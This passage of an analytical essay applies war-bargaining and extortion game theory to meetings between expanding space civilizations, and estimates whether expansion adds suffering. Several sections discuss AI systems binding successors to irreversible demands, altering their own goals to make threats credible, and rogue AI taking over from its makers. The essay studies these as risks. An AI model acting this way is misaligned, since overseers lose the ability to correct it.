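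Projectiles also give less warning over short distances and have more clutter to hide among. Millidge thinks the defender has only a slight advantage inside a galaxy, much smaller than between galaxies, and expects short wars early on in galaxies that two groups of settlers reach at about the same time.

This exception applies wherever two expanding civilizations meet, because both may reach the galaxies between them at about the same time. Those galaxies will also be newly settled, so their defences will be unfinished. With long warning, the two sides could agree in advance to stop short of each other, or each could fortify its last few galaxies before going further. Racing for territory makes both precautions less likely. Even if defence is strong between established galaxies, fighting may break out in the strip where the two frontiers meet. It could stay confined to that strip unless one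 side came to see it as the start of a larger conflict.

The same reasoning applies to civil war. Factions that grew out of one civilization would live close together and know each other's habits and equipment. Korhonen suggests that a civilization's relatives might be its most dangerous neighbours, because they compete for the same habitats and could suffer in any retaliation it provokes.

### Destruction without conquest

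The analysis so far of what an attacker would spend and gain assumes that it wants resources. One that hates its neighbour, or wants to stop something happening there, may attack even if it loses resources by doing so. Millidge grants that such an attacker could keep up a siege indefinitely using a small but noticeable share of its energy budget. It probably could not wipe out a well-dispersed defender, but it could prevent the defender from ever using stars or dense computers safely. Wiblin replies that the campaign would be visible across much of the universe and might draw in other civilizations, and that an attacker with a specific demand could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating.

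A defender might also try to discourage conquest by threatening to destroy its own resources before an invader can take them. In a discussion attached to *Hidden universal expansion*, an essay on runaway colonization, one participant objected that a powerful attacker with a firmer commitment could overcome a weak threat of this kind. Another noted that carrying out the threat would suit an attacker whose aim was to eliminate a future competitor, so the threat would deter only an invader that wanted the resources.

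Physical chain reactions would be worse, because they could make destruction easy however hard conquest was. If an attacker could make stars explode from a distance, or collapse them into black holes, a small force might ruin a galaxy it could not hold. Hanson assumes that civilizations would keep away from any star that outsiders could set off, and Millidge's dispersed habitats would already be doing so. But habitats could not dodge vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space discussed in Cook's appendix, or deflect it with lasers. Anyone able to trigger it would not need an army or a border, and only galaxies that the expansion of space had already carried out of range would be safe.

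## Why civilizations might threaten or fight even when war does not pay

Human states have fought many wars that left both sides worse off, so a civilization might attempt conquest between galaxies even if it stood to lose more than it gained. The political scientist James Fearon made such wars the central puzzle of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why two sides don't agree on a settlement beforehand if both know that fighting will bring losses.

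### The bargaining model of war

Suppose civilizations A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides a and b. A can expect p − a from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − b, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives A a share x with

p − a < x < p + b.

The width of this range is a + b, the combined losses that peace would avoid. Say the two sides dispute 1,000 galaxies, A has a 60% chance of winning, and the losses from fighting would be equivalent to 100 galaxies for A and 200 for B. Any treaty that gives A between 500 and 800 galaxies is then better than war for both. Strong defences widen the range by increasing the attacker's losses. If A's losses from attacking would exceed its expected winnings, p − a is negative, and A has no reason to fight even if B offers nothing.

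Fearon assumes that p has a single true value (even if the two sides estimate it differently), that neither side likes to gamble, and that the sides can divide what they are arguing about. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to a war between AI systems and humans, and notes that it stops being useful when one side is far stronger than the other. If A is sure to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, p − a is close to 1, and the only treaties in the range give A practically everything. The model therefore suits a meeting between two expanding civilizations, but it gives a species on one planet no reason to expect a tolerable treaty with one.

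Under these assumptions, there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to war, so explaining war requires identifying what stops them from reaching it. Fearon finds hidden information and unenforceable promises convincing as obstacles, but is doubtful about a third, stakes that can't be divided.

### Hidden information

Overconfidence can eliminate the bargaining range. If A puts its own chance of winning at p₁ and B puts A's chance at p₂, they can agree only if p₁ − p₂ is less than a + b. In the example with 1,000 galaxies, peace would become impossible if A's estimate exceeded B's by 30 percentage points or more. Fearon adds that two rational sides could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, so the underlying obstacle is whatever keeps them from sharing it. Both sides want to avoid war, but each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength or resolve to get a better deal.

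A small calculation shows how this leads to war. Suppose both sides agree that A would win half the time. War would cost A 10% of the stake, but A knows only that B's cost is somewhere between 0 and 20%, with every value equally likely. A can safely demand half. If it demands 55%, B will fight if its own cost is below 5%, which has a one-in-four chance of being true. A's expected share is then

0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × (50% − 10%) = 51.25%,

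which is better than the safe 50%. In fact 55% is A's best demand, so a perfectly rational A accepts a 25% risk of a war that both sides would regret. B cannot help by announcing its costs, because every B would claim that they were low. Fearon's example is July 1914, when German leaders heard clear warnings that Russia would fight and discounted them as bluster. B could send a more convincing signal by doing something that a weaker B would not dare to do, such as mobilizing an army, but actions like that carry a risk of war themselves.

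Technological maturity should help with part of this, because if both sides have reached the same technological limits, neither has to guess what the other's weapons can do. AI might also help, since two AI systems could in principle inspect each other's code and see how the other would respond to a demand. But Goldstein expects information problems to be worse than usual in a conflict between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and different kinds of minds may analyse the same evidence differently. The same difficulties could arise between two civilizations that evolved separately, although older and more capable civilizations would probably be better than we are at assessing the other side.

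A civilization may also have military reasons to keep secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had good intelligence and a good plan of attack, but couldn't have proved this to the Russians without spoiling the plan. A civilization that relies on hidden factories and sensors for its defence would have the same problem, because showing them to a neighbour would make them targets.

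Light delay makes information about the interior of a large territory old, but it could still reveal an army long before the army arrives. A force that sets out from a million light years behind the border at 2% of the speed of light (the practical limit Hanson suggests for moving resources in bulk) takes 50 million years to reach it, and the light from its departure arrives 49 million years earlier. Decisions are harder to observe than armies. If a neighbour's government equally far from the border changed its mind about war, nobody at the border, including its own commanders, would know for a million years.

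### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Let A's chance of winning be p₁ if it attacks first and p₂ if B does. No peace can hold when

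p₁ − p₂ > a + b,

because whatever the treaty says, at least one side gains by breaking it. If defence has the advantage, the left side is small or even negative, and this cause of war mostly disappears between well-fortified civilizations. It would remain a danger wherever surprise counts for a lot, as in newly settled galaxies at a frontier.

A shift in power can cause war even if surprise gives no advantage. Suppose the disputed territory yields 1 unit per period and both sides value each period at 99% of the one before, so that the whole future is worth 100. B would win a war half the time today but only 40% of the time from the next period on, and war would cost B 10 units whenever it happened. If B fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, A will use its new strength to drive B down to 0.3 units per period, which is just enough to keep B from fighting. Even if A tries to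 buy peace by handing over everything in the first period, B gets only 1 + 29.7 = 30.7, so B attacks. In Fearon's general version, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the weight on the next period and p₁ and p₂ are now A's chances of winning before and after the shift. B does this because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack.

Patience makes this problem worse, because the more the two sides care about the distant future, the less A can achieve by being generous for one period. Civilizations that plan for billions of years would presumably be very patient. Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones, which give A many periods to compensate B. Goldstein worries about sudden jumps in the power of near-future AI systems, but a technological ceiling would rule out most such jumps between mature civilizations. The main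 exception is a build-up of forces at the border, as in Hanson's nightmare. It would be slow and perhaps visible from far away, which leaves time for a deal but also for a preventive attack.

Territory can be a source of power, in which case a side that concedes some now will be weaker later. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. This problem should matter less in conflicts over galaxies. Fearon finds that it arises only if the smallest piece one side can hand over greatly changes the odds of victory, and a civilization with a million galaxies can give them up one at a time.

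AI could remove much of the underlying difficulty by making promises binding. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects machine intelligence to change how well agents can commit themselves, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. A civilization that feared a preventive attack might build border guardians that could not exploit its growing strength, and let its neighbour inspect them. The neighbour would have to inspect them locally, because a violation deep inside the other civilization's territory could go unseen for a million years. The paper is a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. It is about AI on Earth, so applying it to aliens is an extrapolation.

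Indivisible stakes are the least convincing of Fearon's explanations. Sides that cannot divide a prize can compensate the loser or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. In Clifton's version, which suits advanced civilizations, the two sides run the war on a simulator they both trust and give the prize to the simulated winner. If the prize is worth d, the first side would win with probability p, and each side would lose c by fighting, then the sides can expect pd and (1 − p)d from the simulation, and c less than that from a real war. But the loser still has to hand over the prize, which is one reason to accept Powell's (2006) conclusion that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

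Goldstein adds that it is hard for very different parties to agree on limits to a war. Human armies have sometimes spared cities or prisoners because both sides had them and could recognize the same limit. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and aliens may have nothing like either. The line where two frontiers first touched could serve as a border, since both sides can see it without sharing a culture, but no equally obvious line separates acceptable threats from unacceptable ones.

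### The dark forest

The dark forest argument has a much bleaker conclusion than the bargaining model. It comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which every civilization hides because any civilization that discovers another will destroy it. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, traces the argument to two premises: no civilization can be certain of another's intentions, and even a weak neighbour might become a threat through explosive technological growth.

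Naudé models this as a game in which Earth first decides whether to broadcast. An alien civilization that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and gives the aliens a positive payoff, the value of never having to worry about Earth again. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens therefore strike, and Earth, expecting this, does better to stay silent. In a second game, the aliens already know about Earth and choose whether to attack. If they hold back, Earth gets the same choice with the same payoffs, so they attack first.

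This result depends almost entirely on the assumed payoffs. Contact brings no benefits, an attacker loses nothing by striking, and an attack never fails or attracts attention. Naudé mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's position, but the payoffs leave out that risk. The attacker's reward is also somewhat circular, because destroying Earth is worth something only if Earth would otherwise have attacked. If an attacker lost even a little by striking, both sides could safely hold back as long as neither expected the other to attack. The game would then have a peaceful outcome as well as a violent one, and which one occurred would depend on what each side expected.

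Fearon thinks that two states whose only problem was this kind of mutual fear could resolve it by talking. Alien civilizations light years apart may find that harder. In *A Game of Stars*, a paper on signalling to aliens, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) point out that supporters of contact have tended to assume that each side could decode and translate the other's messages, and that this assumption raises philosophical problems the debate has hardly touched.

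The argument changes once striking has risks and peace has benefits. Let h be the chance that the neighbour will destroy you if you leave it alone, r the chance that your own strike leads to your destruction, and g the gain from peaceful contact, with your survival worth 1. Leaving the neighbour alone is worth (1 − h)g − h, and striking is worth −r. Striking is better only if

h > (g + r) / (1 + g).

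Korhonen estimated r = 0.185 for an attacker who is 95% sure of each of four things. If contact brings no benefit, that attacker should strike only if it thinks the neighbour is at least 18.5% likely to destroy it. If contact is worth a tenth as much as survival, the threshold rises to about 26%.

A common reply is that the dark forest assumes extreme risk aversion. Steven Firth argues that the trap arises only because both sides prefer safety to reward (reported in Koberlein, 2023, *Place Your Bets*). On his account, we would know a good deal about any aliens we met. They evolved under the same physics, must have cooperated to develop technology, and, if they could cross interstellar space, had probably survived serious social and environmental crises. Both sides would gain a lot from cooperating, and both would probably know it.

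This reply is right that the game leaves out g, but it relies too much on the aliens' character. Building technology requires cooperation within a species, but the Europeans who devastated the Americas also cooperated very well with one another. Even a civilization so averse to risk that it cared only about survival, and so set g to zero, would still have to compare h with r, because striking might get it killed too. The dark forest argument therefore only works if a strike is nearly certain to succeed and nearly impossible to trace. Without a weapon that can do this, extreme caution is a reason to hide or spread out, but not obviously a reason to strike.

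In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many more exist unobserved, and that their presence could prevent the trap. A civilization might hold back from attacking, for example, because any others watching would learn that it was dangerous.

The argument assumes that civilizations can hide and that one blow can destroy them. Two expanding civilizations that each hold thousands of galaxies could not easily hide or be destroyed in one blow. Naudé's second argument applies better to them. Resources are finite, so even a peaceful civilization has a reason to settle its surroundings before an aggressive one does. This predicts a race for territory, after which the two sides would have a border to negotiate and Fearon's model would apply again.

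### When extortion pays

Clifton treats extortion as a failure of cooperation similar to war. Carrying out a threat harms the victim and also costs the threatener something, so both would prefer an outcome in which nobody carries it out. But the threatener can profit on average even if many of its threats fail. Suppose the concession it wants is worth d, carrying out the threat would cost it e, and the victim gives in with probability q. Making the threat pays when qd > (1 − q)e, or

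q > e / (d + e).

If the concession is worth 1% of the threatener's resources and carrying out the threat uses 0.1%, the threatener expects to gain as long as the victim is more than about 9% likely to give in. A threatener that expected refusal nine times out of ten would still make the threat, and would then carry it out nine times out of ten. The amount of suffering threatened affects this calculation only by making the victim more likely to give in.

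If the victim refuses, the threatener loses e by carrying out the threat and gains nothing from that victim. A threatener that is free to reconsider will therefore usually back down, and a victim that knows this can ignore the threat. To be believed, the threatener has to make itself unable to back down, for example by setting up a machine that carries out the threat automatically if the victim refuses. The threatener then has to follow through whenever it has misjudged the victim, who may care less than it supposed, may doubt the commitment is real, or may have firmly committed not to give in. A threatener that deals with many neighbours might also carry out a threat to protect its reputation, much as Fearon describes states fighting one damaging war to discourage future challengers.

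People find it hard to bind themselves like this, and laws generally stop them from trying. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, expects AI systems to find it much easier because they could alter their own code. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might change its own goals to threaten more effectively or to resist blackmail. This works only if others can observe at least part of those goals.

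### Racing to commit

If a binding threat can extract concessions and a binding refusal can defeat a threat, each side has an incentive to commit first. Kokotajlo's standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if they crash. If neither driver can see whether the other still has a wheel, and each thinks the chance that the other has already thrown it out is below 10%, each does better on average by throwing out their own than by swerving, so both do it and they crash.

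Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences are especially prone to races to commit first. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to any credible threat themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to bind itself before learning what the other has done, although all would do better if everyone first took the time to learn more. The race depends on when each side learns about the other's commitments, which need not match the chronological order of events. An AI could enter the race long before contact by reasoning about what others are likely to have committed to.

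*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a case in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before checking what the other has done is possible. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. Computers on Earth might be able to check each other's commitments within a fraction of a second, but civilizations a billion light years apart would have to wait at least a billion years. If they make commitments less than a billion years apart, neither can know about the other's when making its own, and according to relativity there is no fact about which came first.

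But light delay also weakens the motive to commit first, because doing so helps only if the other side sees the commitment before making its own, and across a billion light years it probably won't. A civilization that understood this would know that an early, aggressive commitment probably wouldn't intimidate anybody and might well conflict with another civilization's commitment. Clifton finds that transparency has similarly mixed effects on Earth. Close monitoring could reveal somebody building a doomsday device in time to stop them, but being watched also gives a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel.

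Commitments that seem reasonable can also lead to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but that define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. Suppose the available deals are those in which A gets u and B gets 1 − u². The Nash solution gives A about 0.58 and B about 0.67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 0.62. If A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and B insists on Nash, they go to war over a difference of about 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, each believing that the other is demanding more than its fair share.

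Even a civilization intelligent enough to cross space may have made its commitments when it understood much less, because, as Kokotajlo argues, the pressure to commit early applies before an agent has had time to become wise. He holds this argument tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a fix in which each side promises to withdraw its 60% demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But a neighbour who knows about the promise can exploit it by demanding more, so each side may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

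*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) adds this kind of miscoordination to Fearon's list of causes. It argues that capable AI systems might fail to avoid conflicts that are bad even by their own standards, and that some conflicts that would be terrible by ours might not seem bad to them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues the opposite, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the claim that a small overlap between commitments need not escalate into disaster. This weaker claim would still be valuable if it held up, because we should expect overlaps to be small when both sides are trying to be fair.

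### Threats that a civilization can carry out at home

Strong defences can make a threat to invade or bombard a neighbour empty, but they do not block a threat to create suffering inside the threatener's own territory, for instance by running vast numbers of simulated minds in pain. The threatener only has to send a message across the border. Strong defences even help the threatener, because the victim would have to conquer the threatener's territory to stop the suffering.

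A threatener could do this on an enormous scale with a small part of its resources. In the grabby aliens model, a typical civilization might hold ten million galaxies. If it used 0.1% of them, as in the example above, that would be 10,000 galaxies.

A threat to cause suffering works as extortion only if the victim cares about that suffering. A civilization that valued only its own territory and citizens would have no reason to give in, although a threatener that knew enough about it might get around this by simulating minds that resembled its citizens. A civilization concerned about suffering wherever it occurred could be vulnerable, and the more it cared, the more it might concede. Compassion removes most other sources of suffering, but it might attract threats of this kind.

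The victim also has to learn of the threat. A civilization that ignored all messages would be hard to extort, but it would give up trade and treaties too, and a threatener might commit itself to carrying out a threat before learning that its messages were ignored. The threatener needs to know whether the victim has complied. This is fairly easy to check by telescope if the demand is for galaxies or a retreat from the border, but much harder to check if the demand is to change laws or abandon some research.

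The hardest requirement is to convince the victim that the threat is real. A computer that simulates suffering gives off heat like any other, so a distant observer could not tell whether the threatener was carrying out the threat or doing something harmless and lying about it. Lying takes fewer resources, and a victim that knows this should be sceptical, for the same reason that German leaders in 1914 disregarded Russian warnings. To prove that it was serious, the threatener could let inspectors in, publish the instructions that bind its machines, or begin carrying out the threat on a small scale. The last option would cause suffering even if the victim then gave in. The victim may also be reluctant to give in because nothing stops the threatener from coming back with a new demand, as Finland feared that Stalin would.

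### Threats across millions of light years

Delays of millions of years need not make such threats impractical. A threat sent to the Virgo cluster would bring its first response after about 100 million years. If both sides want one more exchange to check that the other has kept its word, the total is 200 million years. That is only a little over 0.1% of the 150 billion years before cosmic expansion isolates the galaxy groups, which leaves plenty of time to benefit from whatever the threat had won.

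Whether a threat is worth making depends on how patient the two sides are. If a threatener values each million years 1% less than the one before, a concession that arrives after 100 million years is worth about 37% as much as an immediate one. If the 1% drop happens every 10,000 years instead, the concession is worth almost nothing. Civilizations that spread across the universe over billions of years are probably patient enough, although a civilization could keep expanding because its settlers compete with each other, without anybody planning that far ahead.

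Neighbours that share a border might have outposts only a few light years apart, which could negotiate within decades if each had authority to act for the territory behind it. Delay would therefore limit extortion mainly between civilizations that are far apart. Extortion would be impossible beyond the horizon set by cosmic expansion.

Delay could also make extortion more dangerous where it does occur. Over long distances, a threatener can't respond flexibly, so it has to rely on a fixed rule, such as carrying out the threat if no sign of compliance has arrived by a certain date. A victim that agreed to the demand but replied late, or whose reply was misread by the machines enforcing the rule, would suffer the same result as one that refused. The threat might be carried out after the threatener's values had changed completely, or after everyone who wanted anything from it was gone. But the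 prospect of such changes makes distant threats less believable, so a sensible threatener would make fewer of them.

### Refusing to give in

Many people who think about these problems expect mature agents to refuse to give in to threats. If a civilization never gives in, q is zero, and anyone who threatens it loses e and gains nothing. Others that understand this will leave it alone, so a firm policy of refusal does the civilization no harm, because nobody tests it. AI makes the policy easier to adopt and prove, since a civilization could show others the relevant part of its decision-making or modify its goals in the way Miller and colleagues describe. Humans often pay kidnappers because they cannot commit to refusing beforehand.

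Refusal can even protect civilizations that would have given in, as long as threateners can't tell the difference. With the figures used above, indiscriminate threats stop being worthwhile once fewer than about 9% of potential victims would yield. This threshold is lower when carrying out the threat takes fewer resources. If it uses 0.001% of the threatener's resources instead of 0.1%, threats are worthwhile even if only one victim in a thousand yields. If threateners can inspect their neighbours' decision-making, they can target only the civilizations that would yield. This transparency protects civilizations that would refuse, but the others no longer benefit from being indistinguishable from them.

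The policy also works only if the threatener learns of it in time. If two civilizations commit themselves without knowing each other's policy, one to carrying out its threats and the other to ignoring them, the first will carry out its threat against a victim that never considered giving in. Probably the best reason to think such cases would be rare is that a threatener would be foolish to commit itself this way if it expected most mature civilizations to refuse. But it might misjudge what others were likely to do, for example because it had studied only its own history.

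Even two civilizations that refused to give in to threats would need to agree on what a threat is. "Leave those galaxies or we will fight you for them" is extortion if the galaxies belong to the listener and self-defence if they belong to the speaker. If both sides claim the galaxies, refusing to yield to extortion means refusing to compromise, and their demands are again incompatible. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to arrive at similar enough standards of fairness to avoid this. The ability to make conditional commitments doesn't remove the problem either, because each side still gains by making its demands depend less on what the other does.

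DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to others' confidence that they will. This seems reasonable, since mature civilizations would have far better tools for making peace than human states have ever had, and strong incentives to use them, unless earlier commitments already prevented them from doing so.

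## Whether meetings would add to suffering overall

Whether expanding into space would increase suffering depends only partly on conflict with aliens. Earth's descendants might cause suffering in the space they settled even if they never met anyone. If they stayed home, other civilizations might settle the same space, cause suffering there and fight each other over it. A fair comparison takes the region Earth's descendants would settle and estimates how much suffering it would contain if they expanded and if they did not. This comparison leaves out happiness and everything else people might want from the future, so it is not enough to decide whether to expand.

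### What staying home would change

If no other expanding civilization is within range, staying home leaves the region empty and avoids all the suffering that expansion would have caused.

If Earth's descendants stay home in a crowded universe, their neighbours move into the space and meet each other instead. Suppose there are n civilizations and each borders z others on average. Every border belongs to two civilizations, so there are nz/2 borders. If one civilization never expands and the rest fill the gap, the total falls by about z/2, although the missing civilization would have had z borders. If every border is equally dangerous, staying home prevents only about half as many conflicts as Earth's descendants would have been in, because their neighbours have new conflicts with each other.

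Restraint on Earth might also be evidence of restraint elsewhere, if other civilizations reason as we do. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks this effect is probably weak. Tomasik also doubts that people worried about suffering could stop everyone from expanding into space, because somebody would probably go ahead anyway, and whoever did would end up with most of the power. Tomasik therefore recommends a compromise in which these people accept expansion in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

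### Putting numbers on the comparison

The comparison needs seven quantities:

- P, the chance that other expanding civilizations are close enough to meet
- C, the chance that meeting them leads to a war or a carried-out threat
- D, the suffering that such a conflict causes
- H, the suffering that Earth's descendants would otherwise cause in the region
- A, the suffering that others would cause if they held the whole region
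- F, the share of the region that they would actually take
- K, the share of Earth's conflicts that would be replaced by conflicts among others

The expected suffering is then

if Earth's descendants expand: H + P × C × D

if they stay home: P × (F × A + K × C × D).

The table shows two cases, with inputs invented for illustration. The unit is the suffering that Earth's descendants would cause in the region without conflict.

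| | Crowded universe | Nearly empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of others within range (P) | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Share of the region they would take (F) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Conflicts replaced (K) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of conflict (C) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Suffering per conflict (D) | 10 | 10 |
| Suffering under each occupant (H and A) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total if Earth's descendants expand** | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| **Total if they stay home** | 1.09 | 0.05 |
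| Extra suffering from expanding | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Part of the extra that comes from conflict | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In the nearly empty universe, K is zero because a single neighbour would have nobody else to meet. Expansion adds more suffering there than in the crowded universe, but almost none of the increase comes from conflict with aliens. Anyone who thinks we are probably alone should therefore worry mainly about what Earth's descendants would do by themselves. In the crowded universe, others would have caused most of the ordinary suffering anyway, so the increase is smaller and conflict makes up over 60% of it.

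If other civilizations would cause twice as much suffering as Earth's descendants (A = 2), expansion instead reduces suffering in the crowded universe, from 1.95 to 1.48. It still increases suffering in the nearly empty one, from 0.10 to 1.05. If the suffering caused by a conflict (D) exceeds about 30 units and the other inputs are unchanged, expansion increases suffering in the crowded universe too.

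D could be as high as 10 even though a threatener would probably use only a small part of its resources. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect blackmail to use few resources, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. But they also think that minds designed to feel as much as possible could have orders of magnitude more conscious experience, for the same resources, than minds designed for work. Even in humans, the brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and only part of that produces conscious experience. If carrying out a threat took resources equal to 0.1% of the region's, and each unit caused 10,000 times as much suffering as ordinary activity, D would be 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Nobody knows whether 10,000 is realistic.

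The formula also leaves out suffering caused by preparing for a meeting, which could go on for a billion years even if no meeting ever happens. Tomasik suggests that AI systems might plan for war by simulating large numbers of possible battles in enough detail that the simulated participants could suffer.

### Tomasik's threshold

Tomasik made an earlier version of this calculation without a term for conflict. Suppose that expansion guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as expansion by a typical alien civilization. Expanding is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But human values might not guide the expansion. Competition could distort them, or an AI with other goals could take over. If that happens with probability Q, and the result is as bad as expansion by aliens, expanding causes

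Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5

units of suffering. At Q = 0.5 this is 0.75, so the chance of aliens has to exceed 75%.

Aliens might lose control to their own AI systems too. If both sides run a 50% risk of this, and a rogue AI causes R units of suffering, the threshold becomes

(R + 0.5) / (R + 1).

It is 50% if rogue AI causes no suffering, 75% if R is 1, and about 95% if R is 10. The worse we expect rogue AI to be, the less a difference in compassion between humans and aliens matters, because a rogue AI would replace either of them.

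Tomasik thought it hard to justify a probability above 75% that aliens would come, but also mentioned an argument that the chance is quite high. Riché later estimated the share of the space that others would take at 64% and 84%, on either side of 75%, while the chances of having neighbours under SSA are mostly far below 75%. With Tomasik's other inputs, whether expansion increases or reduces suffering can therefore depend on the choice of anthropic assumption. Overall, Tomasik estimated about a 70% chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevented.

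### Whether others would be worse

Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization, partly because we seem much more empathetic than the average animal. That impression could partly be bias, since people tend to approve of the values they grew up with. And some causes of human empathy, such as the benefits of trade, might apply to any species that develops advanced technology.

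In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, DiGiovanni expects no argument on this point to be robust, because we have only one example of a species that might colonize space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, in part, to animals, but they have also built factory farms, committed genocides and shown more planned aggression than is usual for a primate.

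Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should prefer colonization by humanity's descendants, because what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. They are comparing it with human extinction, but the argument also applies to a humanity that survives and stays home. It is weaker for somebody who counts only suffering, as their own model shows. Let x be the ratio of good to bad that humanity's descendants would create. Aliens have a worse ratio, r × x, and create only a fraction a as much good and bad combined, because they are indifferent to most of what we care about. The suffering they cause, relative to ours, is

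a × (1 + x) / (1 + r × x).

If humanity's descendants would create twice as much good as bad, and both r and a are one half, this comes to 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. The aliens would then produce a worse balance of good and bad than humanity's descendants, but a quarter less suffering. They would cause more suffering only if a were above two thirds.

Humanity's descendants could cause more suffering than aliens would if they colonized the same space. Tomasik notes that simulations run by our descendants are more likely to be sentient than those run by random aliens, because people tend to simulate creatures like themselves. An alien civilization might fill a galaxy with machines that aren't sentient.

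### Studying what aliens value

Jim Buhler, in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues that somebody should study what aliens are likely to value, and knew of nobody doing so in 2023. Evidence about alien values would help predict whether a meeting would bring cooperation or conflict, whether aliens would use our region of space better or worse than we would, and what they would neglect that humanity could usefully focus on. Buhler thinks predicting those values is no harder than modelling how aliens spread. Biologists and psychologists already study which traits evolution is likely to produce on other planets, but have paid little attention to morality.

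In a related series of essays, Buhler proposes that expansion selects against concern for suffering. Suppose two groups compete for the same space and both want to create pleasure, but only one minds causing suffering. That group has to spend time and resources making sure that its machines don't suffer, that its values won't drift and that it won't provoke a terrible war, while the other just expands. The largest territories should therefore tend to belong to those who care least about suffering, whether they came from Earth or elsewhere.

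The strength of this effect depends on how caution affects expansion. In the earlier example of two civilizations a billion light years apart, each spreading at half the speed of light, a delay of 10 million years before launch would reduce the distance Earth's side covers by only 2.5 million light years out of 375 million, or less than 1%. A permanent loss of speed matters much more, because a civilization that travels 10% more slowly can reach 27% less volume. A civilization can therefore think carefully before departure without losing much territory, but it could lose a lot by adopting safeguards that slow every ship.

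Brauner and Grosse-Holz report two reasons to expect weak selection. Carl Shulman argues that agents who want to create value would be only slightly disadvantaged against agents who care only about expanding. Paul Christiano argues that competition favours patience over selfishness, since a patient altruist gathers resources first and uses them for good later. Tomasik grants that Christiano's argument is valid but doubts that humane values, which have only mild control over the world today, would gain much more in future.

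Buhler answers that concern for suffering is harder to postpone than a wish to create happiness. A civilization can wait until it has claimed its galaxies to decide how to make happy minds, but it can't wait that long to check whether the minds running its ships are suffering, or to work out how to avoid a disastrous war with a neighbour it has already met. This is a good reason to expect some selection, but Buhler is very unsure how much it matters. Strong defences would also limit the selection, because a more ruthless neighbour can't easily replace a civilization that holds its territory securely. Most of the selection would therefore happen during the race for empty space.

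Fear of aliens could make Earth's descendants less humane long before any meeting. Tomasik relays Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even a united civilization might rush to build more powerful successors because it expected competition from elsewhere, and might not have time to verify that those successors shared its goals.

### If civilizations are similar on average

Riché's "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" goes further than Buhler's argument. It holds that a civilization descended from humanity would produce about as much value, per unit of resources, as other civilizations that colonize space. Riché suggests this might be true because we may know too little about how a species' traits affect its distant future to predict any difference, and because evolution and competition may allow only a narrow range of species to colonize space. The hypothesis fails if humanity is unusual in some way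 with predictable consequences, or if only our own precise values matter and we pass them on to our descendants.

Riché combines this with a second hypothesis, that others will claim most of the resources whether or not humanity expands. If both hold, preventing human extinction matters much less for the very long-term future. It is more important to make sure that any civilization Earth does send out has good values. Among other things, Riché proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, so that a rogue AI would be less likely to spread. People could remove the preference once they were confident that they could correct the systems' behaviour.

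In the formula, Riché's two hypotheses make H and A equal and P × F close to 1, so suffering under the two occupants nearly cancels out. Conflict does not, because it depends on how many parties there are as well as on what they are like. With P close to 1, the remaining difference is about

(1 − K) × C × D.

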